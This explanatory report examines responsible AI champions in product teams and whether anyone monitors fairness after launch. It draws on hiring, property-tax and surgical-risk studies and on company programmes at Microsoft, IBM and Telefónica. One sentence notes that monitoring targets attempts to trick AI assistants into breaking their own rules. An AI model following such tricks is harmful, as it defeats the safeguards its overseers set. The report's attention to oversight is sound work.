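# Responsible AI champions in product teams and the ongoing monitoring of fairness

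## Background: fairness in AI products and who looks after it

Responsible AI is the effort to build and run artificial intelligence in line with human values and social norms, and fairness between groups of people is one of its main concerns. Some companies name a responsible AI champion in each product team. The champion has a main job, such as engineering or design, but also advises colleagues on responsible AI and passes concerns on to someone with the authority to decide on them. One reason to have champions is that a product can pass a fairness test before launch and later start treating some people worse, when perhaps nobody is checking.

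### What unfairness in a product means

In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, an early study of how commercial teams deal with unfairness in AI, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) gave a broad definition to any product manager who asked for one. They defined unfairness as any case in which AI systems "perform differently for different groups in ways that may be considered undesirable". Under this definition, somebody has to judge which differences are undesirable. Hardly anyone minds, for example, if a music service suggests different songs to teenagers and pensioners.

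Some AI systems make unfair decisions, turning down members of one group for loans, jobs or school places more often than they should. Researchers call this an allocative harm because the system is handing out something scarce. Other systems provide worse service to some groups. A developer of image-captioning software told Holstein and colleagues that customers had complained because the product recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major celebrities from others. The same developer's team found that their captioner often labelled pictures of female doctors as nurses. Researchers call this a representational harm because the output repeats a demeaning assumption about women.

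A large case of the first kind came to light in 2026. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, examined 4 million job applications that 3.4 million people had sent to about 150 employers. A single vendor's models labelled every application "recommend" or "do not recommend" for the employer. Ryan General (2026), in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, reported that the platform was pymetrics, which Harver now owns. The researchers applied a rule from US employment practice to each position, flagging it if any group's recommendation rate was less than four-fifths of the most-recommended group's rate. About 26% of applications from Black candidates, and 15% of those from Asian candidates, went to positions flagged for a low recommendation rate for the candidate's own group.

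Earlier researchers saw very little of this in the same vendor's data because they pooled all the positions together. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, Stanford HAI's plain-language summary of the study, explains that if a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns cancel out in the average. The study estimates that 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have gone forward if the tool had recommended them at the rate of the most favoured group. Employers made the final choices, so this figure doesn't show how many people missed out on a job.

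As a simplified example, suppose a company sells a tool that screens job applications. A model trained on past applicants scores each new applicant, the tool recommends those with high scores, and a busy recruiter mostly reads the recommended applications. One product team builds the tool and maintains it for all the employers who buy it.

### From design to launch, and after

Work on such a product begins well before anyone writes code. *Set up a service team at each phase*, British government guidance for digital services, calls the first phase discovery, when the team finds out what users need and plans what the first prototypes will explore. For the screening tool, this is when the team decides what a "good" applicant is. If they choose "someone like the people our customers hired before", and those customers tended to hire men, the team has built a bias toward men into the product from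 the start, probably without noticing.

Next, the team collects training data. Most of the practitioners Holstein and colleagues interviewed saw this data, more than the model, as the best place to fix unfairness, but they said that doing so can be hard. An engineer working on automated essay scoring needed examples of African American students with high scores for the model to learn from, but the data the company collected contained very few. Once the engineers have the data, they train a model and try it on applications it has not yet seen. This is the natural time to test for fairness by comparing how the tool treats men and women, older and younger applicants, and different ethnic groups. If the gaps look acceptable, the team launches the product.

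After launch, the team monitors the service, fixes what breaks, answers users and keeps changing the product. For example, engineers retrain the model on newer applications, the company signs up a hospital chain when all its earlier customers were shops, or someone changes the score an applicant needs for a recommendation. Any of these changes can create a fairness gap that the test before launch could not have caught, because the product in use is no longer the one that was tested.

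The fairness of an AI product can change even if nobody changes the product. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) includes a proof that can be applied to hiring. If a new training scheme raises the share of well-qualified applicants in one group, and those applicants look the same to the model as well-qualified applicants did before, the model's error rates within each group stay the same. A promise of equal error rates therefore still holds. But the proportion of that group the tool recommends changes, so a team that checked for equal proportions before launch can no longer rely on that result. In real hiring, qualified people may well not keep looking the same to the model, as the proof assumes, and then the error rates can change too.

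Some real-world evidence comes from property tax. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) tracks home valuations in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Fairness drift means a change over time in the gap between groups. The county is a good place to observe it because the assessor revalues each area only once every three years, so taxable values stay fixed in between while house prices change.

In the county's southern suburbs, the assessor had long valued cheap homes at a higher fraction of their market price than expensive ones, so their owners paid a higher effective tax rate. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. As the prices of cheap homes caught up with their official values, the disparity shrank by nearly a fifth by Liu's measure, before the assessor had revalued any houses.

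The assessor then introduced a machine-learning model, one area at a time. In Chicago, in 2021, it removed about half of the bias against cheaper homes. In the southern suburbs, in 2023, it had no detectable effect. Rising prices had already reduced the bias there, and that same year the boom stalled in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest, which left the new values there too high. Anyone who tested the model only once would have reached a firm conclusion that depended on where and when they tested.

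A job-screening tool scores each applicant afresh, so it does not freeze values as a tax assessor does, and we can infer little about hiring from the size of Liu's effect. But the general mechanism also applies to hiring, since a model is trained under one set of conditions and stays in use after they change.

A team can only test for problems it has thought of. One technical director told Holstein and colleagues that people start with ethnicity and gender, but the groups that matter depend on the product; for software that grades writing, they might be native and non-native speakers. In the accompanying survey, 51% of respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after a system was released.

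### The product team and its manager

A product team builds and runs one product, and its members come from several trades. Another piece of British government guidance, *What each role does in a service team*, lists their roles. User researchers study the people who will use the service. Designers shape what those people see and do, and content designers write the words. Developers write and maintain the code, a delivery manager removes obstacles, and a larger team may have a performance analyst who collects data on how the service is doing. A team that makes an AI product will usually also have data scientists or machine-learning engineers, who prepare the data and train the models.

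Several roles on that list include a duty to make the service accessible to disabled people, but none includes a broader duty to check that it works equally well for different groups. The guidance covers public services and was not written with AI products in mind, so it is only limited evidence about AI product teams. Still, it illustrates how a task can matter to a whole team without being in anyone's job description.

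The product manager decides what the team works on. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes product managers as owning the product from the first idea through delivery and later changes. They connect business aims with users' needs and the engineers' work, and they often come from business, psychology or design, with no formal training in computer science. In the company with the screening tool, the product manager chooses whether the engineers spend the next fortnight on a fairness check or on a feature a big customer has asked for. If the check finds something worrying, the product manager is also the first person who could hold back the launch.

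That choice may not be free in practice. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The managers saw themselves as guardrails, meaning people who uphold standards set by the company's leaders and have little independent authority over ethics. Engineers and ethics specialists tend to see them as gatekeepers, who can let an ethical concern through or stop it. One manager said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". All 25 worked in the United States and most were in the technology industry, so the finding may not apply elsewhere. Still, if it is roughly right, a product manager whose leaders never mention fairness is unlikely to delay a launch over it.

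### From lone advocates to formal jobs

How companies handle fairness has changed a good deal since researchers first asked about it, but the early studies still explain where the idea of a champion came from.

Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners in 25 product teams at 10 large companies, and surveyed another 267 people. Most of the teams they interviewed had no measures of fairness. They looked for fairness problems after a customer complained or a newspaper ran a story, whereas they looked for security flaws in advance. A software engineer said that once a model is released, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 36% of respondents said that their team did not prioritise fairness at all. The industry as a whole may have been doing worse, since the researchers deliberately approached teams whose products had been in the news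 for bias, and many of the people who agreed to talk cared about the subject.

In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) found much the same among people trying to change things. In late 2019 they interviewed 26 practitioners in 19 organisations, all of whom did some work on responsible AI. Eleven did it in their own time, outside their official job, and fourteen worked without a team. Their employers mostly acted under pressure from the press or regulators. One interviewee reported running into the question "Whose job is this?" whenever the subject came up. Another sent screenshots of bad results to influential colleagues.

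Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had examined a model due for release and found signs of bias. Rakova and colleagues already used the word "champions" for those who had persuaded their leaders to make responsible AI a company-wide priority. Nobody had appointed these champions, they had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews, and some took career risks to do it.

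Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They found that, in contrast to earlier studies, those from about 2023 onwards often include practitioners describing established procedures for fairness testing, and that companies now employ people under titles such as responsible AI engineer or AI ethics specialist. Researchers' questions have also become more detailed. Holstein and colleagues had started by asking product managers whether their teams regularly discussed fairness. In *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) could ask 21 fairness specialists from universities and companies how to test for fairness when business needs limit what a tester can do.

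Specialists are the most likely to report that testing is well established, because testing is their job. Surveys and interviews with a wider range of staff suggest that it is more uneven. Smith, Luka and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in jobs related to product management, about half of them product managers. Only 30% said they had carried out fairness or bias testing in their work with generative AI. About 43% had taken some training in responsible AI, and a fifth had done none of the eight responsible practices listed in the survey.

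For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries. The practitioners knew they should consider fairness, although some at first confused it with accuracy. They cleaned and rebalanced their data, and some tested their models, but inconsistently and often without writing down what fairness meant for the product. They frequently postponed work on fairness when a deadline was close or a promised feature was still missing.

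## What a responsible AI champion is

When a team drops its fairness check close to a deadline, it may be because nobody on the team had the job of objecting. A responsible AI champion takes on that job alongside another one, and can escalate serious objections to someone more senior.

Suppose the champion on the team that makes the job-screening tool is one of its data scientists. In an ordinary planning meeting, she hears that the company is about to sign up a hospital chain. She points out that the team tested the tool for fairness on people applying to work in shops, and suggests testing it again on applicants for nursing jobs. The product manager says there is no time. The champion cannot stop the sale, but she can take the matter to someone more senior. She spends most of her week preparing training data.

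A responsible AI champion is a member of a product team who spends a small share of her working time on responsible AI. Because she works inside the team, she hears about changes as they happen. She advises the team and escalates concerns, but has little or no power to decide what it does. These features identify a champion better than her title does, because companies use the same title for quite different positions, and people who do much the same work can have different titles.

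### Microsoft's champions

Microsoft has written about its champions since 2020 and is the best-documented case. Its own staff wrote nearly all of this material, so it is good evidence of what the company wants champions to do but weak evidence of what they actually do.

O'Brien, Sweetman and colleagues, in *How global tech companies can champion ethical AI*, introduced the role to outsiders in January 2020. All four authors worked at Microsoft. They described a "Champ" as an expert whom employees in a given place or work group can go to for "awareness, advice, assistance and escalation", and they listed five duties:

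- raising awareness of responsible AI in their teams;
- helping teams carry out the practices that the company prescribes, throughout the life of an AI feature, product or service;
- advising leaders on the benefits of responsible development and on the harm that AI could do unintentionally;
- identifying difficult questions and sensitive uses of AI, and escalating them;
- fostering a culture that thinks about customers and about the wider world, by building up a community of "evangelists" for responsible AI.

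Most of this is teaching and persuasion. A champion could do it all well without ever running a fairness test, although helping a team with prescribed practices might well include one. The duty to escalate is the most concrete. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) defines a use of AI as sensitive if it could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. A tool that helps decide who gets a job would presumably qualify.

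The champions O'Brien and colleagues described all had other full-time jobs. They took on the role because the subject interested them or because they were already leaders in it, and seniority mattered less than commitment. An engineering team's champion might be a data scientist who also knows some social science. A champion in a sales team would instead need to notice when a prospective customer wants AI for something sensitive. In an online course on AI governance, Microsoft repeats the five duties almost word for word and adds that the leaders of engineering and field teams nominate the champions.

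Microsoft does not publish how many hours the role takes. According to its *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*, from May 2023, nearly 350 people at the company worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. For the other 220 or so, it was "a core part of their jobs", which sounds like more than an extra task. The company did not say how many of these people were champions, so the figures don't show how much time a typical champion spends on the role.

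#### Where the idea came from

Microsoft already had champs for other subjects, including security and open-source software. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that security and privacy were the two most prominent precedents, and each had a clear turning point. For security, it was a 2002 memo from Bill Gates on "trustworthy computing", which led Microsoft to change how it develops software. For privacy, it was the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, which Microsoft chose to apply for customers worldwide. In 2023 Microsoft also listed accessibility among the programmes it had copied.

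Fairness is like security and privacy in that it needs attention from every team, and most teams have no specialist in it. But once somebody has found a security hole, people rarely argue about whether it is one, whereas they may well argue about whether a gap between groups is unfair. A responsible AI champion who has found a gap may therefore have more persuading to do than a security champion.

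Some champions started as volunteers. Microsoft's *Guiding hands*, which describes the groups that steer AI projects in the company's IT department, explains that employees interested in technology, law and governance were already meeting to explore responsible AI. When the company's central Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019, decided that every AI project should have an impact assessment, these groups became official teams of champions. They resemble the volunteers Rakova and colleagues interviewed at about the same time, but Microsoft gave them a title and a procedure.

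#### The chain above a champion

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) dates the champions programme to 2020 and lists the more senior roles added since. The most senior body is now the Responsible AI Council, which Microsoft's president and chief technology officer lead and which includes vice presidents from every part of the business. Each vice president has a division lead, who puts new policies into practice. Within a division, each organisation has one or more lead champions, who steer a team of champions. Microsoft calls this a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central function sets the rules and people in each division apply them.

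So a champion with a concern has somewhere to take it. It is harder to tell how often champions do this. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses, and about 30% came from members of its responsible AI community who build custom systems for customers. That community includes people who aren't champions. Company policy also requires a review of any use that meets the definition of a sensitive use, so many of these submissions may have been routine rather than prompted by a concern.

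#### Reviewing impact assessments

An impact assessment is a document in which a team sets out what its AI system is for, what harm it might do and how the team will reduce that harm. Champions review these documents, and Microsoft has described the procedure in its IT department:

1. While a system is still in design, the engineers register it in an internal portal and enter the name of the champion who should review it.
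2. Before release they complete a much longer assessment, with details of the data, the potential harms and the remedies.
3. If the system uses generative AI or has a sensitive use, experts from the Office of Responsible AI, security, privacy and other teams review it too.
4. Once the system has passed every review, the team can launch it.

This is in slight tension with the online course, where Microsoft writes that champions focus on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". A reviewer who can withhold approval is doing some policing, unlike one who can only comment. Microsoft doesn't say which kind a champion is, and the difference matters to anyone who hopes that champions will stop unfair products. In a slide about GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, Microsoft (2025) says the product team does the risk work and completes the review "with support from the RAI Champ".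 That is consistent with champions only commenting, though one slide is weak evidence.

### Whether the job includes monitoring after launch

None of the five duties expressly includes monitoring a product after launch. The closest is the duty to help teams with prescribed practices throughout a product's life. Whether that covers fairness monitoring depends on what Microsoft prescribes after launch. Microsoft wrote in its 2025 report that product teams must collect user feedback and sort and fix problems that arise after release. A champion could help with that, but feedback is a poor way to find a fairness gap. For example, a rejected applicant doesn't know how the screening tool treated anyone else, so she can't complain about the difference.

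The later documents add little. The portal procedure, as Microsoft describes it, ends when the system goes live. Microsoft's 2026 report has a section on the period after release, which describes work by security staff, incident responders, and product and legal groups but does not mention champions. Most of the monitoring in that section is meant to detect attacks, such as attempts to trick an AI assistant into breaking its own rules, and none of the examples compares how well a product serves different groups of people.

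Microsoft's published description of the champion's job does not include monitoring fairness after launch. Champions may do this anyway, without Microsoft having written about it, but anyone who argues that it is part of the job is either reading the description generously or proposing an addition to it.

### IBM and Telefónica

IBM calls its champions "AI ethics focal points". IBM (2024) describes them as the first people to contact in their business units, with training in AI ethics. They look for ethical concerns, reduce the risks of particular projects and forward cases to IBM's AI ethics board when necessary. IBM has them partly because of its size. Santa Clara University's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible ethical AI* points out that one central board could not oversee more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries.

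Focal points seem to have more power than Microsoft's champions. In *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, an article on IBM's website, Reed explains that a focal point starts an assessment when an issue comes up. Low-risk cases can end there, while higher-risk ones go through a formal assessment and on to the board. Reed's source, a case study by the research firm Gartner, presents this as a way to finish low-risk projects faster. The focal point therefore largely controls which cases the board sees. If a focal point wrongly judges a screening tool to be low-risk, the board may never get to correct the mistake.

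Benjamins, then chief AI and data strategist at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, wrote in *A new organizational role for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the company came up with the title "Responsible AI Champion" independently of Microsoft. The champion's duties were to inform, educate, advise and escalate, coordinate with departments such as security and legal, connect experts with one another, and manage change. In an organisation that was just starting, Benjamins wrote, this was "more a role than a fulltime job".

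Telefónica's champion is a step removed from the product. A team with an ethical doubt first tries to settle it alone, then asks a community of volunteer experts, then the champion, and finally a group of senior experts from several disciplines. Benjamins thought a data protection officer, who oversees how a company handles personal data, would make a good champion. Someone in that post would seldom belong to a product team.

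The role may have changed since. Telefónica's *What is responsible AI* reports that the company approved a new governance model in 2023, with defined roles and responsibilities. In an undated article on its training plans, Telefónica describes champions as "responsible for AI in each business unit", which suggests more responsibility than advising, but it also calls them promoters of responsible AI. In its public summary of the governance model, Telefónica promises periodic oversight but does not mention champions.

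| | Microsoft: champion | IBM: focal point | Benjamins: Telefónica champion (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Work group or product group | Business unit | Business unit or country |
| Working time | On top of a full-time job; no hours given | No figure given | Less than a full-time job, at least at first |
| Main duties | Raise awareness, help with prescribed practices, advise leaders, escalate, build a community | Identify and assess concerns, reduce risks, forward cases to the board | Inform, educate, advise and escalate, coordinate, connect, manage change |
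| Power to decide | Advises and reviews; power to refuse approval unclear | Can deal with low-risk cases | Advises; senior experts take unresolved cases |
| Monitoring after launch | Not an express duty | Not an express duty | Not an express duty |

The last row is the same for all three. IBM comes closest in its technology, because it sells software that monitors AI models for bias and drift and runs its own governance programme partly on its own software. But it does not list checking the results among the focal points' duties. Benjamins wanted ethics to become part of every activity that touches AI, and gave design, development, procurement and sales as examples, but did not include running the product after the sale.

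None of the three companies places its champions firmly inside a single product team. Microsoft comes nearest, with champions "embedded across product groups", but a product group may contain many teams. Being inside a single team matters for monitoring because someone who works on the screening tool every day is likely to hear that a colleague has changed the score an applicant needs for a recommendation, while someone who looks after a whole business unit probably won't.

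### People who are easily mistaken for champions

An embedded specialist also belongs to the product team, but responsible AI is that person's main job. A specialist can spend a fortnight on a fairness test that a champion would have to fit around other work. Microsoft seems to have created some of these jobs in 2022, when it moved members of its Ethics & Society team into groups of user researchers and designers. It described the move as adding "specialist expertise" to those groups. If the new managers gave these people mostly ordinary design work, their role would have moved closer to a champion's.

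A contact person from a central team may know a product well but belongs to the central function and reports to it. For example, Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers, needed a sensitive-use review because it can act on a user's behalf. The central team that runs those reviews worked out the main risks with the company's AI Red Team, which attacks products to find their weaknesses. People who handle hundreds of cases a year will recognise problems that a product team has never met, but they also have other cases to handle, whereas a champion continues to work with the product team after the review ends.

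The product manager is also on the team and has much more say than the champion over what it does. Meghan Wester, the responsible AI coordinator at the Applied AI Institute in Canada, thinks one person should not hold both roles. In BRM Institute's *Ensuring Ethical AI*, she argues that it is "virtually impossible" to do a product manager's job while also considering everything that could have a negative impact. Her institute created a separate coordinator, whose role is similar to a champion's but covers several teams. Wester is describing her own job at one organisation, so she is not a neutral source.

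The two roles overlap at Microsoft, where Jamian Smith, a principal product manager in the IT department, also co-leads its responsible AI team. A product manager could meet the tests of place and working time and could give advice, but escalation would be difficult. The champion in the screening team could take her concern to someone above the product manager. If she were the product manager, she would have to weigh the concern against her own release date, and she could do so without telling anyone else.

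An "AI champion", without the word "responsible", usually has the different task of getting colleagues to use AI more. The AI Center of Excellence in Microsoft's IT department does this kind of work. Like the responsible AI champions, it began with a group of enthusiasts, and it later took responsibility for "designing and championing" how the department uses AI. Its principles include responsible AI, but fairness is not among the six kinds of impact that, according to Microsoft, the department now measures to track the value of its AI projects. Those six include revenue, productivity and cost savings.

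The two kinds of champion are easy to confuse, partly because companies recruit similar people for both. Microsoft chose "early adopters and enthusiasts" as its responsible AI champions, and Benjamins expected most of Telefónica's to be AI or big data enthusiasts who had read up on ethics on their own. Enthusiasts know the technology and will give the role their time. They may also be slower than sceptics to suspect that a product they admire is treating some people badly, although none of these companies has published evidence that would show whether this is true.

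### Two borderline cases

Imagine a different data scientist on the screening team, who has no title but compares the tool's recommendation rates for men and women every month because she thinks somebody should. Like a typical champion, she works within the team, spends a small share of her time on this work and has no power to decide. But she lacks most of a champion's duties. Colleagues don't know to ask her for advice, and if she finds a gap, she has no agreed person to take it to. She is a volunteer, like the members of IBM's "advocacy network", who promote responsible technology without holding an official role.

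She is also doing something that none of the published job descriptions expressly includes. To make her a champion, her manager would need to tell the team what she does and give her a way to escalate problems. The monthly comparison could stay as it is, but without those changes it will probably stop when she moves to another job.

In the other case, people have the title of champion but only partly fit the role. Microsoft's IT department had more than 80 AI projects under way when it described its review portal, and its champions cover six areas, such as "Human Resources and CELA" (the legal and corporate affairs department). If each area had one champion and the projects were divided equally, each champion would have at least 13 to look after. The actual number may be lower, since an area can have several champions.

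An engineer who is the champion for one of these areas does the role on top of a main job, advises and reviews, and has limited power to decide, so three of the four features fit. The fourth, place, fits only for the product that the engineer helps to build, so the engineer is a champion in the full sense only there. The engineer is a part-time reviewer for the other dozen products, and sees each system when its team registers it and again before release, but may hear nothing about it after that.

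## Why name an owner: the argument from diffused responsibility

The colleagues of the volunteer who compares recommendation rates every month may agree that the task matters and still never do it themselves, because each of them assumes that someone else is. This is diffused responsibility, and it is the main argument for giving the task to a named person. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI product can become less fair after launch.
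2. When a task belongs to everyone, people leave it to one another and no one does it.
3. Members of the product team are the first to see changes to the product and complaints about it.
4. If a company names one of them as the owner of the task, that person will do it.

If all four claims are true, a company that cares about fairness should name someone in each product team to monitor it. But any one of them could be false even if the others are true. For example, a team might skip its fairness checks because nobody has the time or knows how to run them, and then naming someone would change very little. The argument also supports only team-level ownership of fairness monitoring, and gives no reason for the champion to also teach colleagues or advise leaders.

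### Fairness can worsen after launch

The drift that Liu measured in Cook County's home valuations was an improvement. Better evidence that fairness can get worse comes from medicine.

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records of about 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. They trained models on the operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They then tested the models on every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black patients with white patients and women with men. The gaps between groups drifted over the decade, whether or not the researchers updated the models.

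The updates are more worrying. Davis and colleagues designed them, as hospitals usually do, to keep predictions accurate for patients as a whole. When fairness was already drifting, an update sometimes restored it and sometimes made it worse. Some updates reduced fairness even when it had been stable. So an engineer who does routine maintenance well, and sees overall performance improve, can make a product less fair without noticing.

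The researchers built these models for the study and ran them on old records, so no surgeon relied on them. They also tested many measures of fairness without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The results are still enough to support the premise, which is only that fairness can worsen. Nobody has measured well how often it worsens in a product like the screening tool. That frequency affects how much of someone's time the job deserves.

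### When a task belongs to everyone

Psychologists have studied diffused responsibility since the 1960s, mostly by staging situations in which a stranger needs help. FORRT's *Bystander Effect* page summarises a review of these experiments. In 48 of 56 comparisons, people helped more often alone than in a group. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53% in groups.

That is a large drop, but it doesn't show that "no one does it". If three people each have a 50% chance of helping, and they decide independently, at least one of them will help about 88% of the time. The stranger would then be better off with three such bystanders than with one reliable one. The premise also requires that people hold back together. This seems plausible in a product team, where everyone faces the same deadline and can see that nobody else is checking. But we should be careful about applying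 these percentages to an office, because a fairness gap is invisible until someone measures it, while a person in trouble is hard to miss.

#### What product managers told researchers

The closest evidence from AI teams comes from Smith and colleagues, who interviewed 25 product managers. The managers saw themselves as guardrails, but some said they did little about responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. Those who said this mostly worked at larger companies with more specialised teams. One of them described "just trusting my colleagues" to have approved a tool already.

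Smith and colleagues do not report how many of the 25 thought this way. The proportion may be higher among product managers in general than among the interviewees, because the researchers found some interviewees through others, and people who agree to talk about responsible AI probably care about it more than most.

In a large company, the belief may also be correct. If a central function reviews every product, a product manager can sensibly leave the matter to it. But even if somebody checked the screening tool before launch, the manager may be wrong to assume that somebody is still checking it.

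Engineers look to the product manager for ethical decisions, and the product manager looks higher up. Smith and colleagues ask who ultimately makes these decisions, and it may be that no one does.

Their survey recruited 303 people in product roles through a website that pays people to take part in studies. The most common difficulty, which 76.57% said they or their team had faced, was a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like. The next most common were a lack of resources or tools (46%), training (39%) and incentives (37%). However, 27% ticked "none", so at least 12 people reported both a lack of clarity and no difficulties, which suggests that some respondents were not reading carefully.

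The survey had no question about whether respondents believed other teams were handling the problem, so the only evidence for this belief comes from the interviews. The nearest option was a lack of clarity about expectations or about relevance to one's own role. Only 17% ticked it, the lowest figure on the list. This low figure may not be evidence against diffused responsibility, because someone who is confident that another team is handling the problem doesn't feel unclear about their own role.

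The 76.57% figure is also a problem for the argument because if most product staff can't say what responsible use of AI would look like, the person the company names probably can't either. Confusion about what to test could be as good an explanation as diffused responsibility for why only 30.0% had tested for bias.

#### What the odds ratios mean

Smith and colleagues also asked respondents whether their organisation had a set of principles, a policy on generative AI, clear incentives, and leaders who had expressed commitment to responsible AI. They then estimated how strongly each was associated with eight responsible practices, controlling for company size and industry. Leadership, principles and policies were each associated with all eight practices. Incentives were associated with all except protecting data privacy and building transparency.

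They report the strength of each association as an odds ratio, and describe the largest as making a practice up to fourteen times more likely. But an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 15% of people without a policy test for bias, their odds are 15 to 85, or about 0.18. An odds ratio of 4 would give people with a policy odds of about 0.71, which is a probability of about 41%. If they were four times as likely to test, the probability would be 60%.

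The table converts the range Smith and colleagues report for each condition. The 15% starting point is only an example, because the true one differs between practices.

| Condition | Odds ratios across the eight practices | Where a practice at 15% would end up |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | 1.94 to 4.42 | 26% to 44% |
| Responsible AI principles | 1.83 to 7.06 | 24% to 55% |
| Policy on generative AI | 2.20 to 14.44 | 28% to 72% |

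These differences are still big. The highest figure, 14.44, is for attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, and the 7.06 is for training in responsible AI. But all the answers are self-reported, and each person answered only once, so we can't tell whether the policy or the practices came first. A company that takes responsible AI seriously will probably both write a policy and test its products, so the policy may not have caused the testing. People who test for bias are also more likely to know that their company has a policy.

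The survey's biggest limitation as evidence for champions is that its list of conditions did not include a named owner, so it can't be used to compare teams that have one with teams that don't. Together, the survey and the interviews give some support to the claim that people leave responsible AI to others, but very little to the claim that naming an owner would help.

The researchers' own recommendations don't include naming a person in each team to monitor fairness. They turned the Google-funded study into a practical guide, whose ten "plays" Smith lists in *The playbook for responsible generative AI development and use*. One of the five for business leaders is to build a governance framework that fosters "a culture of shared accountability" and defines key roles, which a company could use to name such a person. Another is to change incentives, which only 19% of respondents said they had.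 The five for product managers include quick "gut checks", risk assessments and responding to users' feedback over time.

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes a study of AI engineers that comes closer to asking for an owner. The study argues that companies need to settle who is responsible for ethical concerns in the daily running of a project. It also raises the question of whether companies recognise and reward careful testing, so naming an owner is again only part of the remedy.

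### Who sees a problem first

The case for putting the owner inside the product team rests on the claim that team members see problems first. Without that claim, the argument would only support naming an owner somewhere in the company, and a central function might do just as well. Nobody seems to have tested the claim directly, and it probably holds for some kinds of problems but not others.

The argument is most convincing for changes the team makes itself, such as retraining the model, because colleagues will usually hear of them first. Davis and colleagues found that routine updates were among the things that widened gaps, which makes this more important.

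Changes in the outside world are different, because working on a product may not help anyone notice them. House prices moved Liu's measure of fairness, and an engineer on the county's valuation model would have known no more about them than anyone who read the property pages. A team may notice a sudden change in its product's overall behaviour. Davis and colleagues mention a hospital that temporarily switched off its sepsis model after alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic. But a gap between two groups can grow without any such jump, so the team may not notice it.

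The product team probably doesn't see complaints first. A rejected applicant who complains at all will complain to the employer, who may then tell the vendor's sales or support staff, and the product team hears about it last. Contrary to the premise, some of the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed relied on other teams to bring ethical issues to them. Outside researchers published the uneven recommendation rates in the 2026 hiring study.

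So the premise is sound for the product's own changes but weak for most other things. A champion in the team would still need someone to pass on complaints, and would have to measure the gaps regularly rather than wait to notice them.

### Whether naming someone gets the task done

The remaining premise matters most to a company deciding whether to have champions, and opinion favours it. In *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development*, Akbar, Khan and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 150 publications, surveyed practitioners and ranked 20 things that might encourage ethical AI. Appointing leaders to oversee ethics ranked among the most important. But the ranking is based on what people think helps, and they could all be wrong.

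#### Experiments with people

In the summer of 1972, researchers staged thefts of a portable radio left on a blanket at a New York beach. Moriarty (1975), in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, found that people who had agreed to watch the owner's belongings were more likely to notice the theft and, if they noticed it, more likely to stop it. A second experiment, with a suitcase in a cafeteria, supported this conclusion.

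A fairness owner likewise has to notice a gap and then act on it. But watching a radio takes a few minutes, and it is clear what a theft looks like. A champion has to keep looking for years, usually without finding anything.

A much larger experiment took place at Meta, where a programmer who changes some code must ask someone to review it, and can ask a whole team instead of a particular person. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that when a team received the request, each member would leave it to the others. They randomly split 12,500 programmers into two equal groups. For one group, whenever a programmer had asked only a team, the software also assigned one person, chosen at random from the three it ranked most suitable. Changes in this group spent 11.6% less time in review.

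The reviewers did not seem to rush, since the time they spent looking at each change stayed about the same. This randomised experiment on people doing their normal jobs is the best evidence that naming a person works in the kind of company that builds AI products. Meta adopted the system everywhere because of the result.

The experiment also shows how strong the effect is likely to be in a favourable case. Reviews with no named reviewer still got done, but took somewhat longer. A programmer whose code is stuck in review will keep asking until somebody looks at it, but nobody is waiting for the result of a fairness check. A named owner could therefore be more valuable for fairness, because the check would otherwise never happen, or less effective, because no one will complain if she puts it off. We can't tell which from the experiment, and Rigby and colleagues measured speed, not how many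 faults the reviewers found.

In another of their experiments, the software put less busy reviewers at the top of its suggestions. Programmers then picked the top suggestion less often and looked further down the list for someone with more experience. If a manager gives responsibility for fairness to whoever is least busy, colleagues may bypass that person too.

#### An experiment with AI agents

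*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest in form to naming a champion, though it studied teams of AI agents instead of people. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, and the experiment used five of Anthropic's Claude models across the teams.

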